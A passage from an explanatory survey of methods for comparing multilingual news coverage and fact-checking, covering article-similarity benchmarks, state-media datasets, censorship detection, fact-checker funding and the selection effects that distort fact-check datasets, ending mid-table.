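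Two reports can also share a framing but differ in stance. In their own languages, Russian outlets wrote that the ships had violated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, and Ukrainian outlets wrote that 24 Ukrainians faced charges of illegally crossing the Russian border. Both treated the incident as a legal matter, but the Ukrainian outlets only reported an accusation. A program that misses the word "charges" would classify the two sides as agreeing.

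### Scoring whole articles

An article can contain dozens of statements, and many embedding models process only its first 512 tokens. Most current work on comparing articles builds on SemEval-2022 Task 8, a competition that used pairs of news articles from early 2020 in ten languages. Expert annotators rated each pair on several aspects, such as place, time and tone, and gave it an overall rating from "very similar" to "very dissimilar".

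Systems had to predict the overall rating, which measures whether two articles tell the same news story. Annotators had to ignore style, framing and tone, so a Russian and a Ukrainian article about the Kerch Strait could correctly get the top rating even if their framing differed.

The competition graded systems by Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² )

Here x is a program's score for a pair, y is the human rating, and x̄ and ȳ are their averages. The highest possible correlation is 1. If people rate four pairs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and a program gives them 0.80, 0.82, 0.84 and 0.86, the correlation is 1, although all four program scores look high. A correlation of 0.8 means that the two sets of scores rise and fall together fairly closely, not that the program is right about 80 percent of pairs.

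*Global News Synchrony and Diversity During the Start of the COVID-19 Pandemic* compared several models on an enlarged version of this test. The best cross-encoder, which reads both articles together, scored 0.811. An embedding model based on LaBSE, with extra training on news, scored 0.803, compared with 0.680 for LaBSE itself. The embedding model is much faster than the cross-encoder, so it is the better choice for millions of articles.

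### CrossNews-UA: who, what, where and when

The 2022 competition left out Ukrainian and relied on experts. In *CrossNews-UA*, Dementieva, Sukhodolskaya and Fraser (2025) added Ukrainian and used paid online workers. They started with Polish, Russian and English articles from the competition and had a language model extract ten keywords from each. They translated the keywords into Ukrainian and searched Google News, dropping keywords if the search found nothing. This gave 500 pairs of articles. In 203 of them, both articles were in Ukrainian, and the rest paired a Ukrainian article with one in Russian, English or Polish.

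Three workers compared each pair on who was involved, what happened, where and when. They rated each aspect "similar", "somewhat related", "different" or "incomparable", and explained their answer about what happened. Paying the workers for the whole collection cost less than $500, so other researchers could afford to repeat this for another language.

The separate ratings are more useful than one overall score because they show how two articles differ. Two articles about floods might match on what happened and when, but not on where. But none of the four ratings covers framing or stance, so the Kerch Strait reports could match on all of them.

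Dementieva and colleagues tested how well models predicted the workers' answers, using F1 averaged over the possible answers. Guessing would score about a third or less.

| Model | Who | When | Where | What |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5-large, embeddings | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Word counts, after translation into Ukrainian | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| mBERT, embeddings | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
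| Mixtral 8x7B, with instructions | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, with instructions | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.51 |

None of these scores is good. Translating everything and counting shared words worked better than mBERT on three of the four questions. Dementieva and colleagues call "when" the hardest question, partly because the models didn't see publication dates. It was the hardest for E5, but mBERT did better on it than on any other question. The models are small and date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones would probably do much better.

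E5 scored 0.63 on "who" for pairs entirely in Ukrainian, 0.57 for Ukrainian paired with English, and 0.49 for Ukrainian paired with Polish or Russian. Some of this difference may be chance, since each mixed group had only about 100 pairs, with fewer in the test portion. A likely cause is that articles refer to the same person differently, as when a Ukrainian newspaper writes "our President" and a Polish one writes "the President of Ukraine". The software also needs the date to identify the person, because "our President" meant Petro Poroshenko during the Kerch Strait incident and Volodymyr Zelensky a year later.

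### Stories, topics and themes

A researcher may want all reports of one shipwreck, or all reports about migration by sea. Hanley and Durumeric (2025), in *Hierarchical Level-Wise News Article Clustering via Multilingual Matryoshka Embeddings*, trained a model that can group articles at either level. The model represents each article as a list of 768 numbers, of which the first 192 capture its broad theme, the first 384 its topic, and the full list its specific story. They achieved this by changing which pairs of articles counted as matches during training. For the first 192 numbers, every pair counted except the "very dissimilar" ones, while for the full list only the "very similar" ones did.

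The grouping program first merges articles into themes, then divides each theme into topics and each topic into stories. On the 2022 test articles, it scored an F1 of 0.795 for stories. BERTopic, a widely used alternative, scored 0.608 with the same embeddings. Broad groups can still combine unrelated cases. In an older news collection, one theme's keywords included "navalny" and "nisman", the names of a Russian opposition politician and an Argentine prosecutor.

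The paper's abstract gives a correlation of 0.816 on the 2022 test, but its results table lists that score for an extended test in 54 languages. On the original test, the model scored at most 0.799, below the 0.817 that the same base model scored with ordinary training. Both the extended test and the training data consist largely of GPT-4o's translations. A high score on the extended test is therefore good evidence that the model recognises translated copies of an article, but weaker evidence that it can match a Burmese journalist's report with a French journalist's.

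Covering more languages also lowered scores. When Hanley and Durumeric trained the model only on articles in the original ten languages, it scored 0.835 on the original test and 0.799 on the extended one.

### Which events each country's media cover

Once a program has grouped articles into events, a researcher can compare what countries' media choose to report. *Global News Synchrony and Diversity During the Start of the COVID-19 Pandemic* did this with 60 million articles from 124 countries, published in the first half of 2020, and found 4,357 events. It calculated the share of each country's articles that covered each event, then compared two countries like this:

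synchrony = −[ ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m) ]

Here p and q are the two countries' shares for an event, and m is their average. Suppose there are only two events, and one country devotes 80 percent of its articles to the first and 20 percent to the second, while the other country does the reverse. Their synchrony is −0.28. Countries with identical shares have a synchrony of 0, and countries with no events in common have a synchrony of −1.

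Trade was the strongest predictor of synchrony, followed by a shared official language, whose effect varied greatly between languages. In one version of the analysis, sharing a language added 0.125 to synchrony, which was rescaled to run from 0 to 1, but an adjustment of −0.118 for English-speaking countries cancelled nearly all of that effect. The total effect for Arabic-speaking countries was 0.151. All the factors together explained less than half of the variation, and the study covered the start of a pandemic, an unusual time for news.

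Synchrony measures only attention. It treats all articles about an event as equivalent, so if Russian and Ukrainian outlets devoted the same share of their articles to the Kerch Strait, that event would make them look more alike.

*Triangulating Temporal Dynamics in Multilingual Swiss Online News* (2026) cites research in which media type and ownership explained differences in coverage better than language region did. Comparing a Russian state agency with a private Polish tabloid would therefore provide weak evidence of a difference between the two countries' media.

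### 118 million pages of state media

Li and colleagues partly avoid this problem by comparing state media with state media. Their dataset, released in October 2026, has 118 million pages from 136 countries in 114 languages. They took the pages from FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two filtered versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that AI developers use for training. Many pages appear in several crawls, so the dataset has only about 58 million unique articles.

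The ratings of government control come from State Media Monitor, a database of state and public media. It rates the BBC as independent and RT and Al Jazeera as controlled. The ratings measure who controls the editors, not whether the articles are true.

In the English pages, the controlled share of state media rose from 39 percent in 2013 to 93 percent in 2025, with two jumps. In the first, in 2016, the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent ones stayed about the same. The second began around the start of 2024, when the controlled share rose from about 70 to about 80 percent, and continued into 2025. In the second jump, the number of independent pages fell several-fold because their publishers had blocked web crawlers.

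The 93 percent figure mainly reflects a fall in the number of independent state media pages, so it does not show that governments are flooding the web. State media of both kinds made up about 0.36 percent of the English pages in 2013 and 0.19 percent in 2025. These shares and the sizes of the first and last crawls imply that the number of controlled pages per crawl rose only from roughly 300,000 to 350,000, while the number of independent pages fell from roughly 470,000 to 20,000.

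Changes in the ratings account for a small part of the trend. Li and colleagues applied the 2025 ratings to every year, so millions of older pages from the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, count as controlled even though the agency was rated independent until 2025. With the 2022 ratings, the controlled share still rises from 33 to 82 percent.

The pages in a language also don't necessarily come from the country where most of its speakers live. About 7 percent of the Hausa pages in FineWeb-2, or roughly 40,000, come from state media, nearly all of them from independent outlets. Nigeria, where most Hausa speakers live, contributed only 323 pages in any language other than English. Most of the Hausa pages probably come from international broadcasters such as the BBC, which would make them poor evidence of what Nigerian media cover.

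### Russian and Ukrainian state media

Li and colleagues then compared controlled outlets from Russia and Ukraine. They extracted factual statements from the articles, embedded them, and grouped them into topics.

| | Russian articles | Ukrainian articles | Topics | Topics with statements from both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In English | 215,984 | 4,066 | 1,476 | Fewer than 376 |
| In Russian or Ukrainian | 31,000 | 17,951 | 247 | 236 |

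In English, Russian outlets covered events around the world, including Edward Snowden's asylum and the Libyan civil war, while Ukrainian outlets wrote mostly about Ukraine. This is partly because Russian outlets published far more articles. Comparing a country's share of a topic with its share of all articles helps correct for this. Ukrainian outlets published under 2 percent of the English articles but supplied 17.6 percent of the statements about the Kerch Strait incident, so they gave it much more attention than one would guess from the raw count.

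The two sides' native-language articles overlapped much more in topic. Both sides covered the Kerch Strait incident almost equally, but Russian outlets published 96 percent of the statements about the bridge Russia built across the strait. Ukrainian outlets published about two thirds of the statements about the Mejlis, the Crimean Tatars' representative body, which Russia has banned.

The wording differed even where the topics matched. Russian outlets wrote that Crimea had "rejoined" Russia, while Ukrainian outlets wrote that Russia had annexed it. Li and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compare the two sides' statements without naming the countries, and it also found opposing accounts. Hiding the names probably made little difference, since phrases like "illegally-annexed" reveal which side is writing.

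The comparison covers particular outlets, and only three of them are Ukrainian. Two of these, *Uriadovyi Kurier* and *Holos Ukrainy*, are the official newspapers of the government and parliament, and they supplied all the articles in Ukrainian. As might be expected from such sources, topics with mostly Ukrainian statements included the postal service, the energy regulator and prime ministers. The comparison also leaves out Ukraine's independent public media, which account for about three quarters of the country's state media pages in languages other than English.

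### Translation inside the comparison

The native-language comparison also depends on machine translation, because Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite extracted statements from the Russian and Ukrainian articles directly in English. An error at this stage could look like a difference between the two countries' coverage.

The Russian word "присоединение" can mean "joining", "accession" or "annexation". If a Russian outlet uses it about Crimea, translating it as "annexation" makes the outlet seem to take Ukraine's position, while "accession" keeps it close to the Russian government's.

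A different model, a small version of Qwen3, extracted the statements from the English articles. Some of the apparent difference between what Russian outlets write for foreigners and what they write for Russians may therefore come from the use of two models. Both models had instructions to discard opinions, hyperbole and editorial comment, which often contain the clearest evidence of stance.

Errors can occur even without translation. One statement extracted from a Russian outlet's English article calls the Mejlis "the Crimean Parliament", which is a different body. The mistake may have been in the article, or the model may have introduced it; checking would require reading the article. Readers of both languages could check a sample of statements against the original sentences to see how often such errors affect the comparison.

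### When a model reads one country's media

Researchers increasingly use AI models to find and summarise coverage, and the choice of sources can affect the summary. Li and colleagues tested this with 720 questions about 251 disputed territories, asked in the languages of the countries that claim them. Software found relevant articles and gave them to one of four models, which then named the country the territory belonged to.

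They measured bias by comparing answers across languages:

bias = (C − N) / N

C is how often the model agrees with Wikipedia when asked in the language of the country that controls the territory, and N is the average for the other claimants' languages. If C is 80 percent and N is 40 percent, the bias is 100 percent.

A model's answers moved towards a country's territorial claims when it was given articles from that country's state media. The effect was strongest when the articles for each question came only from one country's English-language outlets, with bias exceeding 100 percent for Llama 3.1 8B and Command-R. English articles may be more one-sided because governments write them for foreigners, or English text may influence the models more. Searching the media of all the claimants gave more consistent answers across languages, but those answers agreed with Wikipedia least often, though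 Wikipedia is a debatable standard for disputed territories.

The models in this test date from 2024, but language still affects what newer ones find. In September 2026, Policy Genome's *Narrative Monitor* asked current models political questions in several languages with web search on. Russian state or state-linked media appeared in the search results for 14 of 98 answers in Russian and for none of the 98 matching answers in English. The models didn't necessarily use those sources, but Policy Genome describes a Russian-language answer by a Mistral model, about Armenia's 2026 election, that did follow one.

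### Why a country's media may seem silent

Suppose a program finds no reports of the Kerch Strait incident in a Kazakh newspaper. The editors may have had no interest in the incident or been afraid to report it. Or the newspaper may have covered it in articles that are missing from the archive or that the program failed to match.

| Cause | What else the researcher would expect to see | How to check |
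|---|---|---|
| Missing archive | Few articles from the newspaper on any subject that week | Count its archived articles by date, and visit its own website |
| Failed match | Articles about the incident under other names or spellings | Search by hand in Kazakh and Russian |
| No interest | Little coverage of similar events, and little public discussion | Look at earlier incidents between foreign navies |
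| Censorship | Public discussion and reports in rival newspapers | Compare with social media and other outlets, and ask journalists |

It is best to check the archive first, because missing articles can look like any other cause of a difference in coverage. *Infini-News* (2026), a searchable index of 1.3 billion news articles from Common Crawl, makes it easy to see whether an outlet is included. Outlets are often missing. Press Gazette, a trade publication for journalists, found that only nine of the 50 biggest news sites it analysed allowed Common Crawl's crawler. The gaps are likely to grow, since CNN, NBC and USA Today are among 20 publishers that have opted out, according to Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026).

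The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine, the usual alternative, has similar gaps. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* reported that 241 news sites in nine countries block at least one of its crawlers. More than 340 local US news sites limit its access, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). Links also stop working. When Hanley and Durumeric tried to download 37,394 articles from the enlarged 2022 dataset, 24,871 remained after they removed dead links, unavailable pages and very short texts.

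These gaps are systematic. If independent outlets block crawlers more often than state-controlled ones, an archive will make a country's media look closer to its government than they are. For example, a scandal that only independent newspapers covered could seem to have gone unreported.

Failed matches are also common. The study of 124 countries kept only articles of at least 100 words in which software had matched at least ten names to Wikidata, leaving 15.6 million of 60 million articles. This filter would exclude a short local report with three names, and it would probably remove more articles in languages with fewer Wikidata entries. If a search by hand finds the missing report, the apparent gap in coverage was a software error.

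If a complete archive contains no report of an event, the researcher still has to work out whether the media lacked interest or were censored. Lack of interest is often the better explanation, even for terrible events. The same study cites an estimate that a disaster in Africa has to kill 40 times as many people as one in Eastern Europe to get the same coverage in American news.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Can Self-Censorship in News Media be Detected Algorithmically?*, proposed a test that compares newspapers with Twitter. Their main example is the disappearance of 43 students in the Mexican city of Iguala in September 2014. Words about the case surged on Twitter and in the newspaper *El Universal*, but were unusually rare in *El Mexicano*, a regional paper. They treat this pattern as a sign of self-censorship if it meets three conditions:

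1. The newspaper's use of the words differs consistently from Twitter's during the period.
2. Its use of the words had followed Twitter's before then.
3. At least one other local newspaper does not go quiet.

To find candidates, they score groups of related words:

F = [a ln(a/A) + A − a] + [b ln(b/B) + B − b]

Here a is the number of times the words appeared on Twitter, and A is the expected number. Likewise, b and B are the actual and expected counts for the newspaper. If the words appeared 300 times on Twitter instead of the expected 100, and twice in the newspaper instead of the expected 20, the score is about 130 + 13 = 143.

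The score alone can't identify censorship. If the newspaper had blocked the archive's crawler and b were 0, the score would rise to about 150. A football match that tripled the tweets but left the newspaper's coverage unchanged would still score about 130. Tao and colleagues saw this kind of difference during the 2014 World Cup, when a match between Mexico and the Netherlands caused a surge on Twitter but no clear change in nine Mexican news outlets.

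The third condition helps rule out a general lack of interest, but it also keeps the test from detecting censorship that silences every local newspaper. The test also fails if the government censors social media too. In those cases, a researcher would have to rely on interviews with local journalists, leaked instructions to editors, or outlets that publish from abroad in the same language.

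## Which countries and languages get fact-checked

Fact-check archives have gaps too, often because nobody was there to check. Most languages have no fact-checkers, and a false story that circulates only in one of them will probably leave no record.

### Where fact-checkers work

The Reporters' Lab at Duke University in the United States publishes a yearly census of fact-checkers. Its *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active projects in 116 countries and 70 languages on 1 June 2026, down from a peak of 464 in 2024. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped publishing, making it the first year in which closures outnumbered openings by three to one. Every region except Australia lost a few projects, so the geographical distribution has changed less than the total.

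The 2026 census gives figures for only some places. The others in this table come from Ryan (2025), in *2025 census*.

| Place | Active projects | Date of the count |
|---|---|---|
| World | 437 | June 2026 |
| Europe | 139 | End of 2024 |
| Africa | 66 or 67 | 2022 to 2024 |
| United States | 61 | End of 2025 |
| South America | 38 or 39 | 2022 to 2024 |
| India | About 24 | June 2026 |
| Australia | 4 | End of 2025 |

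The United States has almost as many fact-checking projects as all of Africa, which has more than four times as many people. India has roughly one project for every 60 million people, compared with one for every 5 or 6 million in the United States. In 2025, Iran, Cuba, Saudi Arabia and Cambodia had a single project each, so in each country one team's choices determine much of what an archive contains about local stories.

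The census gives the number of languages but not the number of projects in each. The best recent breakdown is in *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the corrections that users write on X. It lists 185 organisations that the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) has certified or whose certification is up for renewal. They work in 70 countries and 48 languages. English is the main language of 59 of them. Another 23 languages share 102 organisations, an average of between four and five each, and the remaining 24 languages have one organisation each. If one of those 24 organisations closes, its language may disappear from new data.

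English was further ahead in an older count. *Lost in Translation Multilingual Misinformation & Its Evolution* (Quelle, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the study of 95 languages, reports that 86 of the IFCN's 181 verified organisations worked in English in 2023, 11 in Spanish and 10 in French. The fall in English's share from 48 to 32 percent is weak evidence of a real decline, because the newer count includes only each organisation's main language, while the 2023 count may have included organisations that publish in English alongside another language. Duke Reporters' Lab's 2022 census, *Fact-checkers extend their global reach with 391 outlets, but growth has slowed*, counted every language a site uses and found English on at least 166 sites, Spanish on 55 and French on 36.

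In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations, 60.6 percent published in more than one language at least occasionally, up from 52.5 percent a year earlier. Counting only each organisation's main language therefore understates coverage somewhat.

Counts by country can overstate fact-checking coverage. Mexico is one of the 116 countries with fact-checkers, but Erdocia and Walsh note that nobody monitors false stories in its dozens of indigenous languages.

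### Meta's payments

Meta pays organisations in many countries to check posts on Facebook, Instagram and its other platforms. It ended this programme in the United States in April 2025 and replaced it with Community Notes, a system like the one on X. The payments continue elsewhere, but Meta supplied an average of only 34.3 percent of the revenue of organisations that the International Fact-Checking Network surveyed in 2025, down from 45.5 percent in 2024. Since 45.3 percent of organisations also reported a fall in total revenue, Meta's payments have probably fallen by more than the shares suggest.

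Many fact-checking organisations would struggle without Meta's funding. Of the 85 that answered a question about their dependence on Meta, 37.7 percent got more than half their revenue from the company. Ryan reports that Logically Facts, based in Ireland, stopped publishing in 2025 after losing its income from Meta and TikTok.

The next cuts may come in Latin America. On 9 September 2026, Meta began testing Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries, including Mexico, Argentina and Colombia. *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (Buenos Aires Times, 2026) reported that Meta hopes the notes will make paid fact-checking there unnecessary. The company gave no date for this, and fact-checking continues unchanged during the test. The test excludes Brazil, so if Meta later stops paying for fact-checks in the 16 countries, their number could fall in Spanish but stay the same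 in Portuguese. A researcher who didn't know about the payments might conclude that false stories had become rarer in Spanish.

Meta's Oversight Board, which the company funds to review its moderation decisions, has urged Meta not to treat Community Notes as a direct replacement for fact-checking. One of its reasons, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026), is that people who write notes often rely on fact-checks.

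The more immediate problem for researchers is that users don't correct the same posts as fact-checkers. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) looked at posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. Only 3.0 percent of those on Instagram had a note, compared with 20.5 percent of those on X. Meta replied that it now labels twice as many American posts a day as it did under the old programme, and that its notes are still new. Both figures can be right if users mostly write notes on posts that AFP didn't check. Anyone who uses Community Notes to extend a series of American fact-checks beyond April 2025 would therefore be comparing two quite different selections of posts.

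Researchers also lose the warnings that Meta's partners attach to posts, which Peng and colleagues used to build their collection. These warnings have presumably become scarcer on American posts, and they could become scarcer on posts in Spanish too.

### Google and ClaimReview

Google Search no longer displays ClaimReview, the set of named fields that fact-checkers put in the code of their articles. Google (2025) announced the change on 12 June 2025, explaining that people seldom used the display and that the fields can still be used outside Search. Google is also keeping Fact Check Explorer, its search tool for fact-checks, according to beSpacific's *Google Ends Support For ClaimReview*. Researchers therefore still have access to both the format and Google's existing collection.

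But they may get fewer new records. Poynter (2025) reported that fact-checkers had tagged more than 250,000 articles in ten years. A prominent place in search results was a good reason to do so, and a team of five now has less reason to spend time on the code. Full Fact still adds it. Bill Adair of Duke University, who has long promoted ClaimReview, encourages others to add it too, partly because AI search tools could use it.

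The number of tagged articles began to fall before Google's announcement, so the announcement can't have caused this drop. Ryan counted about 40,500 in the first five months of 2024 and 38,000 in the same months of 2025, a drop of 6 percent. The fall could mean that fact-checkers published just as many articles but tagged fewer of them, which a researcher can test by counting the articles on a few organisations' own sites.

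### From a false story to a dataset

A story usually has to get through five steps before it appears in a dataset. Someone notices it, a fact-checker chooses it, the organisation publishes a check, somebody adds the ClaimReview code, and a crawler (a program that downloads web pages) collects the article. The probability of getting through all five is:

P(in the dataset) = P(noticed) × P(chosen) × P(published) × P(tagged) × P(collected)

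Each probability applies only to stories that got through the previous step. Here are invented numbers for two languages, with 100 false stories in each:

| Stories remaining | Language A | Language B |
|---|---|---|
| In circulation | 100 | 100 |
| Noticed by a fact-checker | 80 | 40 |
| Chosen for checking | 50 | 10 |
| Published as a fact-check | 48 | 8 |
| Tagged with ClaimReview | 44 | 5 |
| Collected by a crawler | 40 | 4 |

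A story in language B is at least 40 percent as likely as one in language A to get through any single step, but these moderate disadvantages multiply, so B ends up with a tenth as many stories. If fact-checkers in B noticed 80 stories instead of 40 and nothing else changed, the dataset would still contain only 8 stories from B.

Whether fact-checkers notice a story depends on where they look. In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 78.1 percent of organisations named Meta's platforms among the most common sources of the false content they dealt with, and only 13.9 percent named Telegram. Meta's platforms are enormous, but Meta also pays many of these organisations to check content on them, so the answers are weak evidence that Telegram carries fewer false stories.

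At a seminar described by Erdocia and Walsh, Susan Daly of The Journal, an Irish news site with a fact-checking unit, said her team spends more effort sifting through claims than checking them. Fact-checkers' priorities change. In the IFCN survey, the share of organisations that checked any claims about climate science fell from 75.2 percent in 2024 to 55.5 percent in 2025, and the shares for every other topic fell too. A drop in climate fact-checks over that period could easily reflect fact-checkers' choices and budgets, with no change in what people were posting.

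Choices about which verdicts to publish can distort a dataset as well. In *M4FC* (2025), a collection of fact-checked images and claims in ten languages, nearly all the true claims are in English or Portuguese, and all the Arabic claims are false. A classifier trained on this collection could learn to label every Arabic claim false and still score perfectly on the Arabic part of the test.

Some checks never appear because publishing them is dangerous. Ryan reports that Rosie Pioth, who founded Fact-Check Congo, left the Republic of the Congo after receiving threats over an investigation. In the IFCN survey, 29.2 percent of organisations had faced pressure, restrictions or interference from their governments in 2025.

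The last two steps can remove even more. Quelle and colleagues found 54,150 fact-checks in Google's data, but many IFCN members were missing, so they crawled the members' own websites and found 262,439. Crawling doesn't require tags, but some articles had no field for the claim. The researchers dropped those whose headline and description were both too long to use instead.

The researchers' two sources also covered different periods. The combined collection had about 4,000 fact-checks a month before March 2020, 7,000 a month for the next two years, and 1,000 a month after that. These changes came from joining the sources, so the researchers limited their analysis to the middle period. Someone who didn't know this might mistake the drop in fact-checks in spring 2022 for a drop in false stories.

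Fact-checking sites may become harder to crawl, as news sites have. In the IFCN survey, 14.6 percent of organisations blocked AI companies' crawlers and another 22.6 percent didn't know whether they did.

### One hundred shared stories

Suppose now that the 100 false stories are the same in both languages. Every one of them has crossed the language border. The dataset has fact-checks of 40 in language A and 4 in language B. If the fact-checkers work independently and no story is more likely to be chosen than another, the expected number in both records is:

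expected overlap = 100 × 0.40 × 0.04 = 1.6

A researcher would typically find one or two shared stories, with about a one in eight chance of finding none. The dataset would contain 42.4 different stories on average (40 + 4 − 1.6), so only 3.8 percent of them would seem to have crossed between the languages, even though all of them did.

If the coverage rates were known, one could correct for this by dividing the number of matches by 0.40 × 0.04, or 0.016. But one match would then give an estimate of 62.5 shared stories, two would give 125, and none would give zero. In practice nobody knows the rates, since calculating them would require a full list of the false stories in circulation.

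Fact-checkers aren't really independent. They read one another's work, and Lead Stories credited Maldita.es when it checked the Madrid video on the same day. Let *c* be the share of checks in language B for which the fact-checker simply picked a story that language A had already covered. The other checks are independent, as before:

expected overlap = 4 × [*c* + (1 − *c*) × 0.40]

If half the checks are copied choices, the overlap is 4 × (0.5 + 0.2) = 2.8. An editor who sees an existing fact-check may also decide to work on something else, which reduces the overlap.

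| How fact-checkers in B choose | Stories in both records | Different stories in total | Share that seems to have crossed |
|---|---|---|---|
| They avoid every story that A has checked | 0 | 44 | 0% |
| Independently | 1.6 | 42.4 | 3.8% |
| They copy half their choices from A | 2.8 | 41.2 | 6.8% |
| They copy all their choices from A | 4 | 40 | 10% |

The same 100 stories circulate in every row. Even complete copying gives only 10 percent, because language B has just four fact-checks to match.

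Changes in overlap over time are hard to interpret because fact-checkers may copy each other's choice of stories. The share of organisations that collaborate with others at least monthly rose from 35.3 percent in 2024 to 58.4 percent in 2025, according to the International Fact-Checking Network. Not all of this collaboration involves choosing stories, and some of the partners are universities or charities. But if fact-checkers in language B went from choosing independently to copying half their choices, the overlap would rise by 75 percent without any change in how the stories spread. Very popular stories also raise the overlap, even when fact-checkers have no contact, because both teams are more likely to notice them.

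Copying also spoils a standard way of estimating how many stories the records miss. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching it twice and seeing how many animals turn up both times:

estimated total = (number in A × number in B) / number in both

If the choices are independent, this gives 40 × 4 / 1.6 = 100, the right answer. If half the choices are copied, it gives 57. If all are copied, it gives 40, and the researcher would conclude that language A's fact-checkers had missed nothing.

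Quelle and colleagues found that about a third of repeatedly checked claims crossed languages. Uneven coverage probably lowers that figure and copying raises it, but the data alone can't show which effect is larger.

### The Irish site of the Pravda network

The study by Erdocia and Walsh, published at Dublin City University in July 2026, shows how much the first step can depend on luck. It is a policy report that was not peer reviewed and draws on earlier research, five webinars and a workshop. It does not estimate how much false content circulates in Irish.

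The clearest case is the Irish-language news site of the pro-Russian Pravda network. Fact-checkers at The Journal and a member of EDMO's Irish hub found the site through informal exchanges. EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, is a network that monitors disinformation across the EU.

The site is fairly weak evidence that the network cares about Irish speakers. Automatic translation lets the network add another language to the dozens it already publishes in at almost no cost, and it can reach virtually all Irish speakers in English. Erdocia and Walsh suggest that disinformation is more often about Irish than in Irish. One example is fabricated evidence that outsiders are "overrunning" the Gaeltacht, the areas where Irish is a community language. They give no figures for the site's readership. They also worry that poor machine-translated Irish could end up in the training data of language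 models, which would matter even if nobody read the site.

Erdocia and Walsh also repeat two figures from the webinars, marking both as reported. One is that a major video platform, which they don't name, employs more than 15,000 moderators for English, fewer than ten for some official EU languages and none for Irish. Even if the numbers are right, moderators who work in English may handle posts from all over the world, so the comparison with a language spoken in one country exaggerates the gap somewhat.

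The New York Times reported in October 2021 that 87 percent of Facebook's budget for classifying misinformation went to the United States and 13 percent to the rest of the world. The figure comes from the Facebook Papers, internal documents that a former employee disclosed that year. A Facebook spokesman objected that it left out the company's outside fact-checkers, most of whom worked abroad. The figure is good evidence of a strong focus on one country. It has also been described as the share spent on English-language content, but it doesn't measure spending by language, because English posts from India or Nigeria would fall under the 13 percent.

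### What people have tried

Fact-checkers have built shared databases for particular crises, including one on Covid-19 led by the IFCN and one on the war in Ukraine led by Maldita.es. Quelle and colleagues noted in 2023 that there was no central collection of the world's fact-checks, although such collections exist for images of child abuse and for extremist content. A shared database lets a small team reuse a verdict, and a search that finds nothing is better evidence that nobody has checked the story. However, the database can't contain stories that nobody has checked. It also makes copying easier, which may explain part of any rise in overlap after it opens.

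Regular contact between fact-checkers may bring earlier warnings. Irish fact-checkers used to see American and British claims well before their colleagues on the continent did, because the claims had to be translated first. Fact-checkers' exchanges through EDMO give the impression that this delay is shrinking, and Erdocia and Walsh think AI translation is a plausible reason. Nobody seems to have measured the delay.

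Tiplines help fact-checkers notice stories in private messages, as in the study of the 2021 Indian elections, but only if somebody on the team can read the language. Meta's programme also pays some organisations to run WhatsApp tiplines, so further cuts could reduce how many stories fact-checkers notice as well as how many they check.

In the EU, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to request data from very large platforms. They could use it to look for false stories in Irish or Basque without waiting for a fact-checker to find them. Participants in the workshop that Erdocia and Walsh describe say researchers have so far used it overwhelmingly for English. Platforms' risk reports rarely break figures down by language, and regulators have not yet acted over harm in a minority language. The law may still help, but there is little sign yet that it has improved coverage.

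Translating existing fact-checks is the most direct remedy, and it is getting cheaper. In the IFCN survey, 55.5 percent of organisations used AI for translation, though 36.5 percent complained of poor support for languages other than English. The Journal has published fact-checks in Irish for Gaeltacht communities. It also translated explanatory articles into Polish and distributed them through Polish Saturday schools in Ireland, whose teenage pupils took them home to their parents. The Polish project ended when its funding ran out. Erdocia and Walsh call it a success, but they don't report how many parents read the articles or whether anyone changed their mind.

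The main objection to imported fact-checks is that they miss local stories. Suppose that language B has another 100 false stories that circulate only there, about its own politicians, schools and hospitals, and that the dataset has fact-checks of 4 of those too. Translating all 40 fact-checks from language A would have this effect:

| Stories in language B | Circulating | Recorded before translation | Recorded after translation |
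|---|---|---|---|
| Shared with A | 100 | 4 | 42.4 |
| Local | 100 | 4 | 4 |
| Total | 200 | 8 | 46.4 |

Coverage rises from 4 to 23 percent, which helps readers. But the shared stories now make up 91 percent of the record, although they are only half of what circulates, so a researcher could easily conclude that speakers of B get nearly all their false stories from abroad.

Only people who follow local news in the language can fill that gap, and a few new teams have started to do so. Ryan reports that Thibitisha Fact began publishing in the Democratic Republic of the Congo in early 2025 and that The ClarityDesk opened in South Sudan that June. Meanwhile, researchers should label translated fact-checks as translations, and count a story as present in a language only if they have a post in that language.

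## What benchmark scores measure and where they mislead

Gaps in fact-checking also affect the benchmarks researchers use to test their software. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with recorded answers, and most in this field come from published fact-checks. Scores therefore depend on how good the software is, but also on which claims fact-checkers chose to check, which posts they linked and which verdicts they gave.

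### Correct matches that nobody recorded

A benchmark built from the links in fact-checks lacks most of the correct matches. If a system finds one of the missing matches, the benchmark counts it as an error.

Pikuliak and colleagues measured how many correct matches were missing from MultiClaim, their collection of posts and fact-checks. They took 87 posts and collected the first ten results for each from six search methods, which gave 3,390 different pairs of a post and a fact-check. Three of the researchers judged every pair, and a pair counted as correct if at least two agreed. They found 719 correct pairs, only 96 of which were already in the dataset. In 336 of the 719, the fact-check was in neither English nor the post's language, a kind of match the dataset almost entirely lacks.

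In an invented example with the Madrid video, each post has one recorded match, although any fact-check of the video would help the reader. A good system can therefore lose points for returning a useful fact-check that isn't the recorded match.

| Post | Recorded match | Correct result in A's top ten | Correct result in B's top ten |
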